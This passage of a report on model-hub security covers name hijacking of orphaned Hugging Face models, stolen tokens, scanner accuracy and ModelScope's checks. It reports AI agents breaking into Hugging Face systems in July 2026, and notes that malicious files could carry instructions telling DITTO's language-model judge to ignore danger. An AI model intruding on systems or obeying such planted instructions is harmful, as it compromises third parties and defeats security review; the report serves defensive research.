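The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications, whose catalogue also included many Hugging Face models. The researchers again found listed models with missing authors, registered one of the authors' names and received a connection from the deployed endpoint. This time they gained the endpoint's permissions, which Unit 42 describes as an initial access point into the customer's Azure environment. The damage an attacker could do from there would depend on what the customer had allowed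 the endpoint to reach. The team removed the reverse shells after both demonstrations.

In both cases the customer would have chosen a model from Google's or Microsoft's catalogue and might never have visited Hugging Face. The cloud provider had copied the model's name into its catalogue, and the entry remained after the name's original owner had left Hugging Face.

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now checks daily for orphaned models, whose author's account no longer exists, and marks them "verification unsuccessful" so that customers can't deploy them. This blocks the method the researchers used, which relied on names that had no owner but were still on Google's list. The daily check might still miss an attacker who registers a name within hours of its deletion, if it only tests whether an account with that name exists.

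### Old names in other people's code

Unit 42 found a larger problem on GitHub than in cloud catalogues. The team searched GitHub for code that fetches models from Hugging Face, extracted the model names and checked whether each author's name had become available for anyone to register. Thousands of repositories contained at least one model name with this problem, including well-known projects and some from prominent organisations. Some of the models had been deleted, but others had been transferred, so some of the code still worked normally.

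That number measures how common the weakness was, not how many people an attacker could reach. An abandoned name in an example notebook matters only if somebody runs the notebook. A program's default model name is more dangerous, because the program loads that model for every user who doesn't choose another. Unit 42 found such a case in a popular project, but none of its case studies involves a criminal using the method.

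Model names also carry over from one catalogue to another. Kaggle, a Google-owned data science site, offered thousands of models from Hugging Face, and Unit 42 found several with names that an attacker could have registered. A developer who gets one of these models from Kaggle may not know that it came from Hugging Face.

Unit 42 informed Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face of the problem. The only remedy in its case studies is Google's daily check, and Unit 42 wrote that the core issue remained a threat to any organisation that fetches models by name alone. Its description of Hugging Face's rule dates from 2025, and the rule may have changed since. Developers with old model names in their code can check who currently owns each name instead of relying on the rule.

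Unit 42 advises developers to search their code for model names and review them like any other outside dependency. The search should include default settings, comments and documentation, where names are easily forgotten. For important systems, Unit 42 recommends scanning and checking a model once, copying it to storage the organisation controls and loading it only from there. Pinning a revision also helps, since an attacker's new repository won't contain the commit specified in the code.

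### Stolen accounts

An attacker who steals an account gains control of model names that are still in use, along with the real owner's followers, download history and reputation. The attacker may not need the password, because developers often upload models with an access token, a string of characters that lets a program act for the account. Anyone who obtains a token with write permission can publish a new revision under the owner's name.

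Attackers can collect such secrets through the malicious models already on hubs. The Privacy Filter attack took saved browser passwords and session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. Infosecurity Magazine notes that a stolen session cookie can help an attacker get past multi-factor authentication, the extra check that many sites require after the password. It also cites the security company KELA, which counted at least 347 million credentials taken from about 3.9 million infected machines, or nearly 90 per machine. Those credentials were for all kinds of websites, but a model developer's computer is likely to hold hub credentials too. An attacker who infects one developer's computer could then use that developer's genuine account to infect others.

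Automated accounts are also useful targets for attackers, because many model owners may trust the same one. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes HiddenLayer's early 2024 demonstration against the bot Hugging Face used to convert pickle weights to safetensors. The bot sent converted files to a model's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept. HiddenLayer built a malicious PyTorch model that let it impersonate the bot. An attacker using this method could have sent changes to any repository whose owner trusted the bot and replaced users' models.

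An owner would have had good reason to accept such a change because it came from a familiar account and offered a safer file format. The demonstration is old, so it is weak evidence of how Hugging Face protects its bots today. It is still a useful example because the attacker would not have needed to steal anything from the models' owners.

The criminals behind the fake Privacy Filter, Qwen2 and Llama models all published from accounts that didn't belong to the companies they imitated. A new account costs almost nothing to register, and with enough fake likes it may reach as many people as a stolen one. A stolen account works better against users who check the author's name, because the name would reassure them.

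### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Someone who controls the hub's systems could, in principle, change what any name points to without using the owner's account. In July 2026, AI agents powered by OpenAI's models broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. The company was still assessing whether they had reached partner or customer data. It had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces", and reported that it had verified its published packages and container images as clean.

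The statement about hosted models is weaker than the one about Hugging Face's own software. The company makes its own packages, so it can compare them with what its staff intended to publish. It has no such reference for millions of models from outside authors, so it can only look for signs of unauthorized changes.

At the end of the month, Hugging Face published a 23-page report to which OpenAI contributed (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its models were involved. In an update a week later, OpenAI (2026) stated that none of the models it planned to release soon had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. It added that the unreleased model it had mentioned earlier was an internal research prototype, which it had since deactivated and encrypted. The update concerned OpenAI's own models, not the ones Hugging Face hosts.

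According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face's later investigation found no unauthorised change in the software the company had shipped. It also did not find that the intruders had copied a database in bulk or written to one from the machines it examined. Dubach calls these "bounded findings" and argues that they don't show the intruders were unable to make changes.

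The public evidence suggests that nobody altered the hosted models, but it depends on Hugging Face's records of its own systems. An ordinary user could not check this from a model's name or page, which would look the same either way. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. Otherwise, anyone with a token the intruders had copied could later have published under its owner's name.

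### What a verified badge certifies

Hugging Face displays a verified badge beside some organisations to indicate that it has checked that the named organisation controls the account. The badge gives users a reason to believe that the account openai belongs to OpenAI. The name alone does not establish this, since anyone could have registered it first.

A badge beside an account is most useful against lookalikes. The attackers could copy OpenAI's model card, but only the hub can add the badge. Users have to look for it beside the account, because an author can put any picture in a model card, including a tick. A missing badge proves little, since many honest authors are hobbyists or small research groups without one.

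The badge shows that the operator has checked the organisation's identity, but it doesn't certify the files. The operator does this check once or from time to time, while the organisation can upload new files every day without another check. If a thief uses OpenAI's account, the badge also appears beside the thief's upload. Even if the organisation is genuine, the badge doesn't show that it wrote safe code, trained the model on clean data or had the right to publish it.

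A tick may also mean something other than verified identity. Vertex AI put a green tick beside a Hugging Face model if Google had verified that customers could deploy it there. Unit 42 found that tick beside models whose author accounts no longer existed, including the one whose name it took over. The tick was accurate because the model did deploy, but its container then opened a connection to the researchers' server.

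## What automatic scanning on a hub finds and misses

Hugging Face's verified badge applies to the account behind a model. The company checks the files themselves with automatic scanners, most of which look for attack code. These scanners can't rule out a backdoor in the weights.

### What happens to an uploaded file

Hugging Face scans a repository's files each time an author commits a change. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the scan can take a few minutes, after which a badge beside each file shows the result. A file without a badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing badge doesn't mean the file is clean.

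| Scanner | What it examines | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | every file | signatures of known malware |
| PickleScan | pickle files | the functions that the file imports |
| TruffleHog | repositories and their commits | passwords and access keys left in by mistake |
| Protect AI's Guardian | pickle, Keras and other model formats | known ways of making a model run code |
| JFrog | model files | code, and signs that its purpose is harmful |
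| VirusTotal | public models and datasets | malware and other threats |

PickleScan reads a pickle file's instructions without running them. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the site lists the imported functions beside the file and highlights any that look suspicious. The same page says ClamAV cannot detect pickle exploits, but Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has since added checks for threats specific to AI models.

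JFrog's scanner analyses what the code inside a weight file does, rather than just listing its imports. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that such code isn't always malicious, so the analysis is meant to reduce false alarms. TruffleHog, which Hugging Face added to its automatic checks, mainly protects authors, but it also helps users indirectly by making authors' accounts harder to steal.

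The newest scanner on Hugging Face appears to be VirusTotal, a service that analyses files for malware; the hub's documentation menu listed no newer one in July 2026. VirusTotal (2025) announced in October 2025 that its results would appear on Hugging Face's file pages, and xcid and bquintero put the coverage at more than 2.2 million public repositories. Files sent to VirusTotal can remain available after the hub's own copy is gone. HiddenLayer found that subscribers could still obtain the files from repositories it had studied after the July 2026 intrusion.

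### A warning, not a block

In Hugging Face's test repository *unsafe-model*, users see a warning above the file list that one file is unsafe. The file remains in the list, and its entry identifies the import responsible, a Python function that runs text as code. When Harsh12 asked in *About unsafe file on hugging face* whether such a mark could lead to the closure of an account, the reply was that it was only a warning to the owner and other users. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* likewise reported in 2024 that Hugging Face usually flags a problem without removing the model, and that users download at their own risk.

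Companies can buy stronger protection. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* says that paying customers of Guardian get automatic blocking, and JFrog sells a proxy, a server between a company and the hub, that blocks downloads of high-risk models. Everyone else has to act on the scan results themselves. Someone who downloads a model by name from a Python program may not see the warning, because it is on a web page that the program doesn't display.

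Hugging Face can also disable a repository, as it did with the fake Privacy Filter, but this is separate from the scanners' warnings. The company warns in its documentation that pickle scanning is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves users responsible for deciding whether a file is safe.

### Unsafe, suspicious and malicious

An unsafe file can do something dangerous when a program loads it, whatever its author intended. A suspicious file contains something the scanner can't confirm is harmless. A malicious file is built to do harm. Scanners and platforms often use these words differently, which makes their totals hard to compare.

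By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and reported about 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. The count includes more than malware because Protect AI treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe regardless of intent, since attackers can make harmful code look innocent. MalHug, which looks for malicious models, found only 91 among more than 705,000.

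An "unsafe" label can be correct by the scanner's definition and still mislead a user who takes it to mean "malicious". *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the labels on popular Hugging Face models. It covered 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, and found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them.

| Hugging Face's pickle scan result | Files |
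|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 |
| Caution | 2,998 |
| Unsafe | 21 |
| No valid result | 685 |

The team inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were variants of YOLO, a family of models that locate objects in pictures. The team also found nothing malicious in the 685 files without a result, but with so many lacking one, users can't assume that every pickle file on a popular page has passed a scan.

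Qin and colleagues looked only at popular repositories, and a malicious one may disappear before it attracts many monthly downloads, so the 21 files don't show that Hugging Face's "unsafe" label is always wrong. They do show why honest authors complain. In *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, a publisher of models that rate the severity of software flaws asked how to challenge a warning on its repositories. The reply pointed to the documentation, which gives an email address.

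### Lists of forbidden and permitted functions

Most hub scanners use static analysis, examining a file without running it. A static scanner can be very fast and doesn't expose the machine to the attack. To decide whether a pickle file is dangerous, it usually compares the functions the file imports with a list.

ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, relies mainly on a blocklist of functions that attackers are known to use. It misses attacks that use dangerous functions missing from the list, and it raises false alarms when harmless models need functions on the list. One such function is getattr, which fetches part of a Python object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but YOLO models use it to fetch the part of the network that processes a picture.

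An allowlist names the functions a file may use, and the scanner flags everything else. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, works this way. In *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), Trail of Bits claims that an allowlist can block every known way of exploiting pickle. Attackers can't get past the scanner by finding a function that isn't on the list, but the scanner also flags harmless files from libraries that aren't on it. PickleBall, a research loader that makes a separate list for each library, has a milder form of this problem. It blocked all 84 malicious models in its own test set but refused to load 51 of the 252 harmless ones.

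Hugging Face's PickleScan combines the two kinds of list. Two teams compared it with other scanners in late 2026. Ali and Case (2026) used PickleBall's 84 malicious and 252 harmless files in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. Qin and colleagues used 92 malicious and 959 harmless files, including most of PickleBall's.

| Scanner | Missed, Ali and Case | False alarms, Ali and Case | Missed, Qin and colleagues | False alarms, Qin and colleagues |
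|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 10.7% | 6.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 6.0% | 6.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 97.6% | 100% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | 2.4% | 36.1% | not tested | not tested |

Fickling's results differ most between the two tests. It missed nearly all the malicious files in one and caught nearly all of them in the other, although many of the files were the same. Ali and Case report that it couldn't read PyTorch's archives and crashed on some instructions. The teams may have used different versions or counted failures differently. Both found that it flagged almost every harmless file, so even the higher detection rate would be little help to a user choosing a model.

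The percentages from Qin and colleagues also exclude files that a scanner failed to process. ModelScan completed only 79.3% of its scans. It missed seven malicious files, a reported miss rate of 8.4%, which implies that it scanned 83 of the 92 malicious files. Including the nine it failed to process, it raised no useful alarm about 16 of the 92, or 17%.

Researchers have published many ways to get malicious files past static scanners. Ali and Case tested 29 of them on the four scanners in the table, and each scanner caught between 9 and 19.

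Scanners also start detecting new attacks at different times. In early 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in Keras's safe mode. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face then added rules from Protect AI that referred to the flaw, but that other scanners on the site still missed examples weeks later. Protect AI says Guardian was already warning users about affected models before the disclosure. On either account, some scanners on the hub would have passed a file that another one flagged.

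### The nullifAI models

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face, a case it called nullifAI. Each contained a reverse shell, and no scanner on the site had marked either as unsafe. According to heise online, Protect AI and ClamAV found no problem in the model it examined, and PickleScan apparently didn't recognise the file as a pickle. The files were packaged unusually and partly damaged, but Python could still run the malicious part before it reached the damage.

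PyTorch's usual loading function couldn't open the files as they were, so the models were probably a test of the method, not a working campaign. ReversingLabs reported that Hugging Face removed both models within a day and that PickleScan's developers updated it to detect threats in damaged pickle files. That fixed one weakness, but any scanner that finds and reads the pickle with its own method can still interpret it differently from the program that loads it.

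### How DITTO examines a function's use

A human reviewer who found getattr in a file would look at what the file did with it. Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, to automate this:

1. The machine-learning framework opens the file in the usual way, so DITTO receives the same pickle instructions that the framework would run.
2. DITTO works through the instructions but records any import, function call or change that might be dangerous as a symbol instead of carrying it out.
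3. It discards steps that have no connection to these symbols. On average this leaves 404 of 2,995 steps.
4. It passes the remaining steps to a language model, which judges whether they look like the reconstruction of a model or an attack, and gives its reasons.

For example, only two of the 258 recorded steps mattered in one malicious file from the test. The first imported eval, and the second used it to run the attacker's code. In a harmless YOLO model, DITTO could determine that getattr only fetched an ordinary part of the network.

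DITTO caught all 92 malicious files in the team's test and wrongly flagged an average of seven of the 959 harmless ones, or 0.7%. It took 4.2 seconds per file, while the older scanners took less than 0.25 seconds. When the team removed the third step and gave the language model everything, false alarms rose from seven to 50.

Qin and colleagues built the test set partly from files that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled "unsafe" or hadn't successfully scanned, so DITTO's advantage might be smaller on a random sample of the hub. The results also depend on the language model DITTO uses, which was DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the main test. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no mistakes, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 malicious files, more than a quarter of the total. Those 24 were demonstrations that did no real damage. For example, some ran a command that printed a message.

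The language model's explanations help a reviewer catch its errors. Of the 20 false alarms over three runs, seven contradicted the model's reasoning, and in the other 13 the record contained too little information to show that the file was harmless. A language model also gives attackers a new target, because they can put instructions in the file to ignore the danger. DITTO resisted one such message in a preliminary test, but that is too little evidence that it would resist an attacker who could keep trying different wording.

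### Running the model in a sandbox

In dynamic analysis, the analyst runs a file in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't damage anything important, and watches what it does to the machine. This avoids some of the difficulty of reading the file. The simplest way to watch it is to record its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or contact a server.

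Loading even a harmless model can generate thousands of system calls, most of them from the framework, so alarms based on individual calls are often false. Ali and Case cite an earlier study in which 84% of the flagged models were harmless. In their own test, DynaHug, a 2026 tool that learns the usual calls of one type of model, flagged all 336 files, both harmless and malicious.

In June 2026, Digregorio and colleagues proposed a method called MOAT, which treats loading, using and training a model as separate phases. It defines which actions each framework should need in each phase and flags anything else. For example, a model has little reason to start a new program while it is loading. Fickling also uses an allowlist, but of function names rather than behaviour.

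Digregorio and colleagues tested MOAT on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstrations of attacks and 334 models from PickleBall's test set. They observed no missed attacks and no false alarms, although their summary describes the false-alarm rate as "close-to-zero". They counted only behaviour meant to compromise the machine as malicious, which greatly affects the results because many files labelled malicious in PickleBall's set do nothing harmful.

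ModelShield, Ali and Case's tool, uses a blocklist of behaviour instead. It loads the model, gives it a suitable input such as a random image or some text, and labels each system call with the operation that caused it. It then looks for 195 sequences of actions that indicate an attack. For example, it raises an alarm if the model reads a secret key, connects to an outside server and sends about the same amount of data, but not if the model only reads the key.

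On PickleBall's files, ModelShield raised no false alarms but reported only 47 of the 84 malicious models. Ali and Case examined the 37 misses:

| Reason for the miss | Files |
|---|---|
| The code ran but did nothing harmful, such as printing a message | 23 |
| The test machine lacked a package or wasn't running Windows | 9 |
| The attack was broken or needed a missing file | 4 |
| The file contained no attack and had the wrong label | 1 |

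The first and last rows are arguably not failures. A file that prints "hacked" doesn't harm anyone, although a static scanner should arguably still flag it as unsafe, because it proves that its author could have run other code. The nine files in the second row show a real weakness. Installing the missing packages let ModelShield catch five of them, but it still missed the four that needed Windows. A hub can't prepare a sandbox for every package and operating system that a malicious file might need.

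Malware can also check whether it is running in a sandbox or a virtual machine, as the infostealer in the fake Privacy Filter did, according to The Hacker News. A sandbox may miss an attack that waits for a certain date or input. Static analysis can still find the code in such cases, so Ali and Case recommend using both static analysis and sandboxing.

### The malware that runtime detection found

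Ali and Case then used ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. They confirmed 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, which is about one in 2,600 of the models they scanned there. They describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware.

One of these, LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model, opened a reverse shell. It was disguised as a Qwen2 model that should have needed about 300 MB of weights, but its weight file was 10.2 kB. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it. Hugging Face removed it within two days of Ali and Case reporting it. The other looked like a small add-on for an existing model, but it collected information about the machine, including its list of user accounts, and sent it to outside servers.

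The team ran the older scanners on the same 41 models. ModelScan caught 12 of them, PickleScan 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit 38. ModelShield's score of 41 can't be fairly compared with these, since the list consists of models that ModelShield had found.

A fairer test used 10,000 of the models. The four static scanners together flagged 565, and the team checked each by hand. Only eight were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them. Of the three it missed, two crashed the framework before the attack could start, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing more.

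Ali and Case continued scanning Hugging Face until 19 August, checking another 224,164 models and finding 105 more malicious ones, again including two that they consider real-world malware. ModelShield detected one of these within an hour of its upload, but it already had 126 downloads by then. The other stole a list of previously typed commands, which can contain passwords, and opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face disabled it after the team reported it.

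ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, not counting the download, and finishes 90% of models within 35.5 seconds. PickleScan's median is 0.07 seconds. At ModelShield's average speed, one copy could check about 4,856 models a day and would need about 22 months to scan the nearly 3.3 million public model repositories that Hugging Face had in November 2026. A hundred copies could do it in about a week, and a company of Hugging Face's size could probably afford to run them. The test excluded files larger than 5 GB, so a full scan could take longer.

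### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms if malicious files are rare enough. A realistic rate, based on Düzgün's search, is five malicious repositories among the 226,310 that, according to Faisal, contained GGUF files.

Suppose a scanner catches all five and wrongly flags just 0.1% of the others. Counting each repository as one item:

- harmless repositories: 226,310 − 5 = 226,305
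- false alarms: 0.1% of 226,305, or about 226
- all alarms: 226 + 5 = 231
- share of alarms that are real: 5 ÷ 231, or about 2%

The share depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 28.7% (PickleScan in Qin and colleagues' test) | about 65,000 | less than 0.01% |
| 0.7% (DITTO in the same test) | about 1,584 | 0.3% |
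| 0.1% | about 226 | 2% |
| 0.01% | about 23 | 18% |
| 0.0022% | about 5 | 50% |

PickleScan and DITTO examine pickle files, so the first two rows only illustrate what such rates would mean at this scale. For at least half of the alarms to be real, the scanner could falsely flag no more than about one in 45,000 harmless repositories. A test with a few hundred files, such as the 252 harmless ones on which ModelShield raised no false alarms, can't establish a rate that low.

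Ali and Case found this problem in practice. In their sample of 10,000 models, the static scanners together flagged 565, of which eight (1.4%) were malicious.

For Hugging Face, 231 alarms would still be very useful. At ten minutes each, its staff could review them all in less than 39 hours, but they could not review all 226,310 repositories in that time. They could also deal with many false alarms at once, since a single rule about getattr may account for the false alarms on a whole family of YOLO models.

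A user who sees one of those alarms doesn't know whether it is among the 2%, but the alarm raises the chance that the model is malicious from one in 45,000 to about one in 46. That is a good reason to choose another model if one would do the job. Otherwise, the user needs to know what the scanner found, which a label of "unsafe" doesn't explain.

The fast scanners can also reduce the work of the slow ones. At ModelShield's average speed, checking all 10,000 models took about 49 hours of computing time, while checking only the 565 flagged models would have taken less than three. A hub that did this would have far fewer false alarms to review, but ModelShield would never examine an attack that all the static scanners missed.

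## What ModelScope and other hubs check

Hugging Face shows a scan result beside each file it has checked. ModelScope's public documents describe no such scan, so outsiders have to judge its checks from its software, the data it publishes about each model, and other people's tests.

### Publishing a model on ModelScope

ModelScope describes itself as neutral and non-profit, but it has close ties to Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud's *入驻ModelScope,一起魔搭吧(内附多项开发者权益)* directs people who have trouble with a model to a ModelScope section of Alibaba Cloud's developer site. According to *ModelScope Provider Setup*, a guide for the chat application LobeChat, users must link an Alibaba Cloud account to use ModelScope's API, which lets programs send requests to models on the site. This rule applies to people who run models, so it doesn't show what identification ModelScope requires from people who upload them.

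An author can publish a model from a Python program. ModelScope's *HubApi*, from the documentation for version 2 of its ms-swift toolkit, describes a login with an access token, which lasts 30 days, and a function that creates the repository. The function fills in the Apache 2.0 licence unless the author chooses another, so the licence on a model's page may be a default that nobody considered. The author can also leave the field for the original model's ID blank.

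### What a model's record contains

ModelScope documents the data that programs can request from its site. In May 2026, a model's record included its owner, name, licence, tags, downloads, likes, size, number of parameters, and dates of creation and last change. It also showed whether the model was private or required users to apply for access. It had no field for a scan result, a signature or a verified publisher. A user's public record had only a username, nickname, description and picture.

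The website might show a badge that these records omit, but a company could not use the records alone to make its software refuse unscanned models from ModelScope.

The records do not separate official models from community ones either. The listed owner can be an organisation or an individual, and may not be the developer. For example, the ModelScope page that Siddiq and colleagues cite for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini belongs to an account called LLM-Research. On Hugging Face, the model is under Microsoft's name.

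Comparing the parameter count and file size fields can help expose an empty model. Weights stored in 16 bits take up two bytes each, and the description's example has 30.5 billion parameters and 61.1 billion bytes of files. A fake like qwen2-tiny, which contained no neural network, would be far too small for the model it was presented as. The comparison would not detect a harmful Python file beside a complete set of weights. The date of last change is less useful because it covers both files and settings and comes without a commit hash.

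ModelScope reports whether a hosted MCP service has passed the platform's verification test. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to outside tools. The description does not define the test, which might check only that the service works.

### The five-hub comparison

Siddiq and colleagues compared the security measures of five hubs as of October 2025. The hubs were Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG (another large open hub), OpenMMLab (a project that publishes computer-vision toolkits), and PyTorch Hub (the PyTorch framework's own collection). The researchers read each hub's documentation and policies and checked them against public source code where they could.

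| Hub | Who can add a model | Malware scanning by the hub | Warnings to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | anyone | yes, on every upload | banners about custom code, file badges |
| ModelScope | anyone | none documented | a trust_remote_code warning after download |
| OpenCSG | anyone, with optional content moderation | none documented | none documented |
| OpenMMLab | contributors whose work the maintainers approve | none documented | none documented |
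| PyTorch Hub | anyone | none documented | a prompt before the loader trusts a repository |

None of the five hubs had a comprehensive sandbox for the custom code that a model runs during loading. Even Hugging Face, which had the most protections, did not put a warning in the code examples on model cards, where many users copy their loading command.

This comparison rests on documents and public code. The researchers do not report testing the hubs' defences, for instance by uploading a harmless file that any malware scanner should flag. Their evidence about ModelScope is particularly thin. Their table lists its malware scanning as "None", but the source they cite is the GitHub page of the modelscope library, which runs on the user's machine. That page would not necessarily mention a check on ModelScope's servers. The evidence supports only the more careful wording in their text, "no documented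 platform-level automated scanning".

ModelScope does not appear to have announced scanning, verified badges or signed models since then, in Chinese or English. It could still be checking uploads without publishing the results. That might stop some attacks, but users couldn't rely on it, because they wouldn't know which threats ModelScope checked for or whether it had checked a particular file.

Uploading a known piece of malware to ModelScope would give better evidence than documents, but only if the site blocked the file. If it did so within minutes, it would almost certainly have a scanner. If the file stayed online, the site might have no scanner or one that missed the file.

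### Curated and open hubs

At OpenMMLab, a contributor submits a model through a pull request, which a maintainer reviews before the model joins the collection. TensorFlow Hub, the model collection for Google's machine-learning framework, used a similar procedure. TensorFlow's *发布流程* (2024) encouraged new publishers to make a small contribution, such as fixing a typo, before submitting a model. This gave reviewers some contact with a publisher before they judged the model.

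Review lets a hub refuse harmful code before anyone downloads it, but it doesn't guarantee careful programming. The code analyser Bandit flagged code in 12 of OpenMMLab's 16 repositories (75%), compared with 6.73% of the custom-code repositories on ModelScope. Most of the OpenMMLab findings were harmless assert statements, but four were high-severity warnings about loading untrusted pickle data. OpenMMLab's rate is probably high because its repositories are whole toolkits, which contain more code for Bandit to flag than a typical model upload does.

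Siddiq and colleagues class PyTorch Hub with the open hubs, although it lists only 26 repositories. Bandit flagged code in 12 of them, and the most common weakness was operating-system commands that an outsider might be able to manipulate. A short list of models is therefore not enough to show that anyone has reviewed the code for security.

Human reviewers may be able to check the custom code uploaded to large hubs, even though the usual objection, that there are too many uploads, holds for whole models. ModelScope's reported total grew by about 100,000 models in the nine months to March 2026, or roughly 365 a day. If 4.65% of them had custom code, as in the 2025 count, reviewers would have to read about 17 new repositories a day. At an hour each, two or three full-time reviewers could manage that. Hugging Face would have needed about 20 reviewers in its busiest month, which had 4,898 new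 custom-code repositories.

The real workload would be larger, because owners can change their files after approval and reviewers would have to read each new version. But many new repositories are variants of the same model, so reviewers could skip any code that matched an already approved file.

### Content moderation and security review

Chinese law requires online platforms to remove prohibited content that their users publish. A hub can meet that duty by checking names, model cards and pictures for banned material, without looking for attack code. A repository containing a script that steals passwords could pass such a check if its name, model card and pictures contained nothing banned.

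The usual Chinese term for content moderation is 内容安全, literally "content security", which makes it easy to confuse with malware scanning. A platform that advertises a security check may mean that it filters text and images. OpenCSG's optional moderation is this kind of filtering, so it does not count as malware scanning. Moderators might also test a model's outputs, but ordinary test questions are unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger.

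Some upload reviews have a third purpose, which is to keep unfinished work off the site. GitCode's *AI Community* gives the rules of another Chinese platform that hosts models. It sets a model to draft status in cases such as these:

- the description has fewer than 200 characters or is still the default template;
- the repository contains only a description and configuration files;
- the project's name is just "test" or its Chinese equivalent;
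- large files are missing.

These rules would catch some empty repositories, but they wouldn't have stopped the attacks described earlier. The fake Privacy Filter had a copy of OpenAI's long model card. The fake Qwen2 model had no network, but its malicious script would have counted as an additional file.

When a hub's checks miss an attack, the hub depends on users to report it. On Hugging Face, a user chooses a reason from a menu on the repository's page: an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, or "other". The menu has no separate category for malware. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that the report then opens a public discussion. The discussion can warn other visitors before the company acts, but the attacker can see it too.

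ModelScope's API description gives a general email address and a contact page. Its terms of service link goes to the same contact page instead of the terms themselves. Reports can still work, as Pluto Security's complaint about the false Qwen2 models showed.

### The modelscope library's defaults and flaws

A user who loads a model with the modelscope library depends on the library's defaults as well as the site's checks. The security company Aikido lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.28.0 as vulnerable to an attack through the model_revision setting, which selects a version of the model. Anyone who controlled that setting, for instance through a web service that let visitors choose it, could run Python code on the machine loading the model. The developers fixed this in later versions by adding to the from_pretrained function a trust_remote_code option that is off by default.

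A later release seems to have made an exception to the default. The library's pipeline function, a shortcut for loading and running a model, now checks whether the model's owner belongs to a trusted group and, if so, turns on trust_remote_code by itself, according to an account of the changes on NetEase News. The account quotes the line of code, which turns the option on if either the user's choice or the result of this check is positive. Based on that line, a trusted owner's Python files would run even if the user had explicitly set the option to False.

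This saves users from approving code from well-known publishers one model at a time. But anyone who stole a trusted owner's account could publish code that runs without the user's permission. A user who wants to refuse all custom code should check how the installed version handles the option.

Two other flaws involve configuration files:

| Flaw | How an attacker could run code | Versions listed | Published | Severity |
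|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-51427 | a settings file names a malicious Python module | 1.25.0 | 19 May 2026 | 7.3 |
| CVE-2026-84202 | a settings file contains instructions to build Python objects | all up to 1.40.0 | 1 September 2026 | 8.7 |

GitLab's *CVE-2025-51427* (2026), an entry for the first flaw, links to a change in the library's code. *CVE-2025-51427* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw's severity score. The two flaws' scores use different versions of the rating system, so they don't show that the second flaw is worse.

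The second comes from how the library reads YAML, a text format for settings. OSV's *CVE-2026-84202* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, explains that the library uses an unsafe loader from PyYAML, a common package for reading YAML files. That loader builds Python objects specified by tags in the file, much as a pickle loader does. An attacker can put tags in a model's configuration that run code when somebody loads the model.

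Turning off trust_remote_code would probably not help here, because the harmful instructions are in the settings, not in a Python file. Using safetensors weights wouldn't help either. OSV's entry lists no fixed version, so a cautious user could search the model's YAML files for tags that create Python objects, or open the files with PyYAML's safe loader, which rejects those tags.

### Malicious uploads to ModelScope

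ModelScope removed accounts after Pluto's complaint, which is the closest there is to public confirmation of malicious uploads on the site. Two research teams have looked for attack code there and reported none.

Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on their custom-code repositories, including 3,193 from ModelScope. None reported anything in the code that could run during loading. This is weak evidence of safety because these tools mainly examine weight files, while the study was about Python code. YARA matched something in 200 ModelScope repositories, but 86% of the matches were for the same 3D drawing format it had matched on Hugging Face.

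The other test was Ali and Case's sandbox scan, which found 41 malicious models on Hugging Face and none among 30,000 from ModelScope. At Hugging Face's rate, the ModelScope sample would have contained about 12 malicious models. If the samples are comparable, the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

But Ali and Case considered only two of the 41 to be real-world malware. At that rate, a sample of 30,000 would contain 0.6 on average and have a 57% chance of containing none. The result therefore suggests that people upload fewer demonstrations of attacks to ModelScope, or that the site removes them sooner, though it is very weak evidence about how much real malware is there.

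A count of zero in 30,000 is also consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about one in 10,000. The 170,000 models that ModelScope reported in March 2026 could therefore include up to about 17 malicious ones of the kind the sandbox can detect.

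## What Vertex AI adds to a hub's checks

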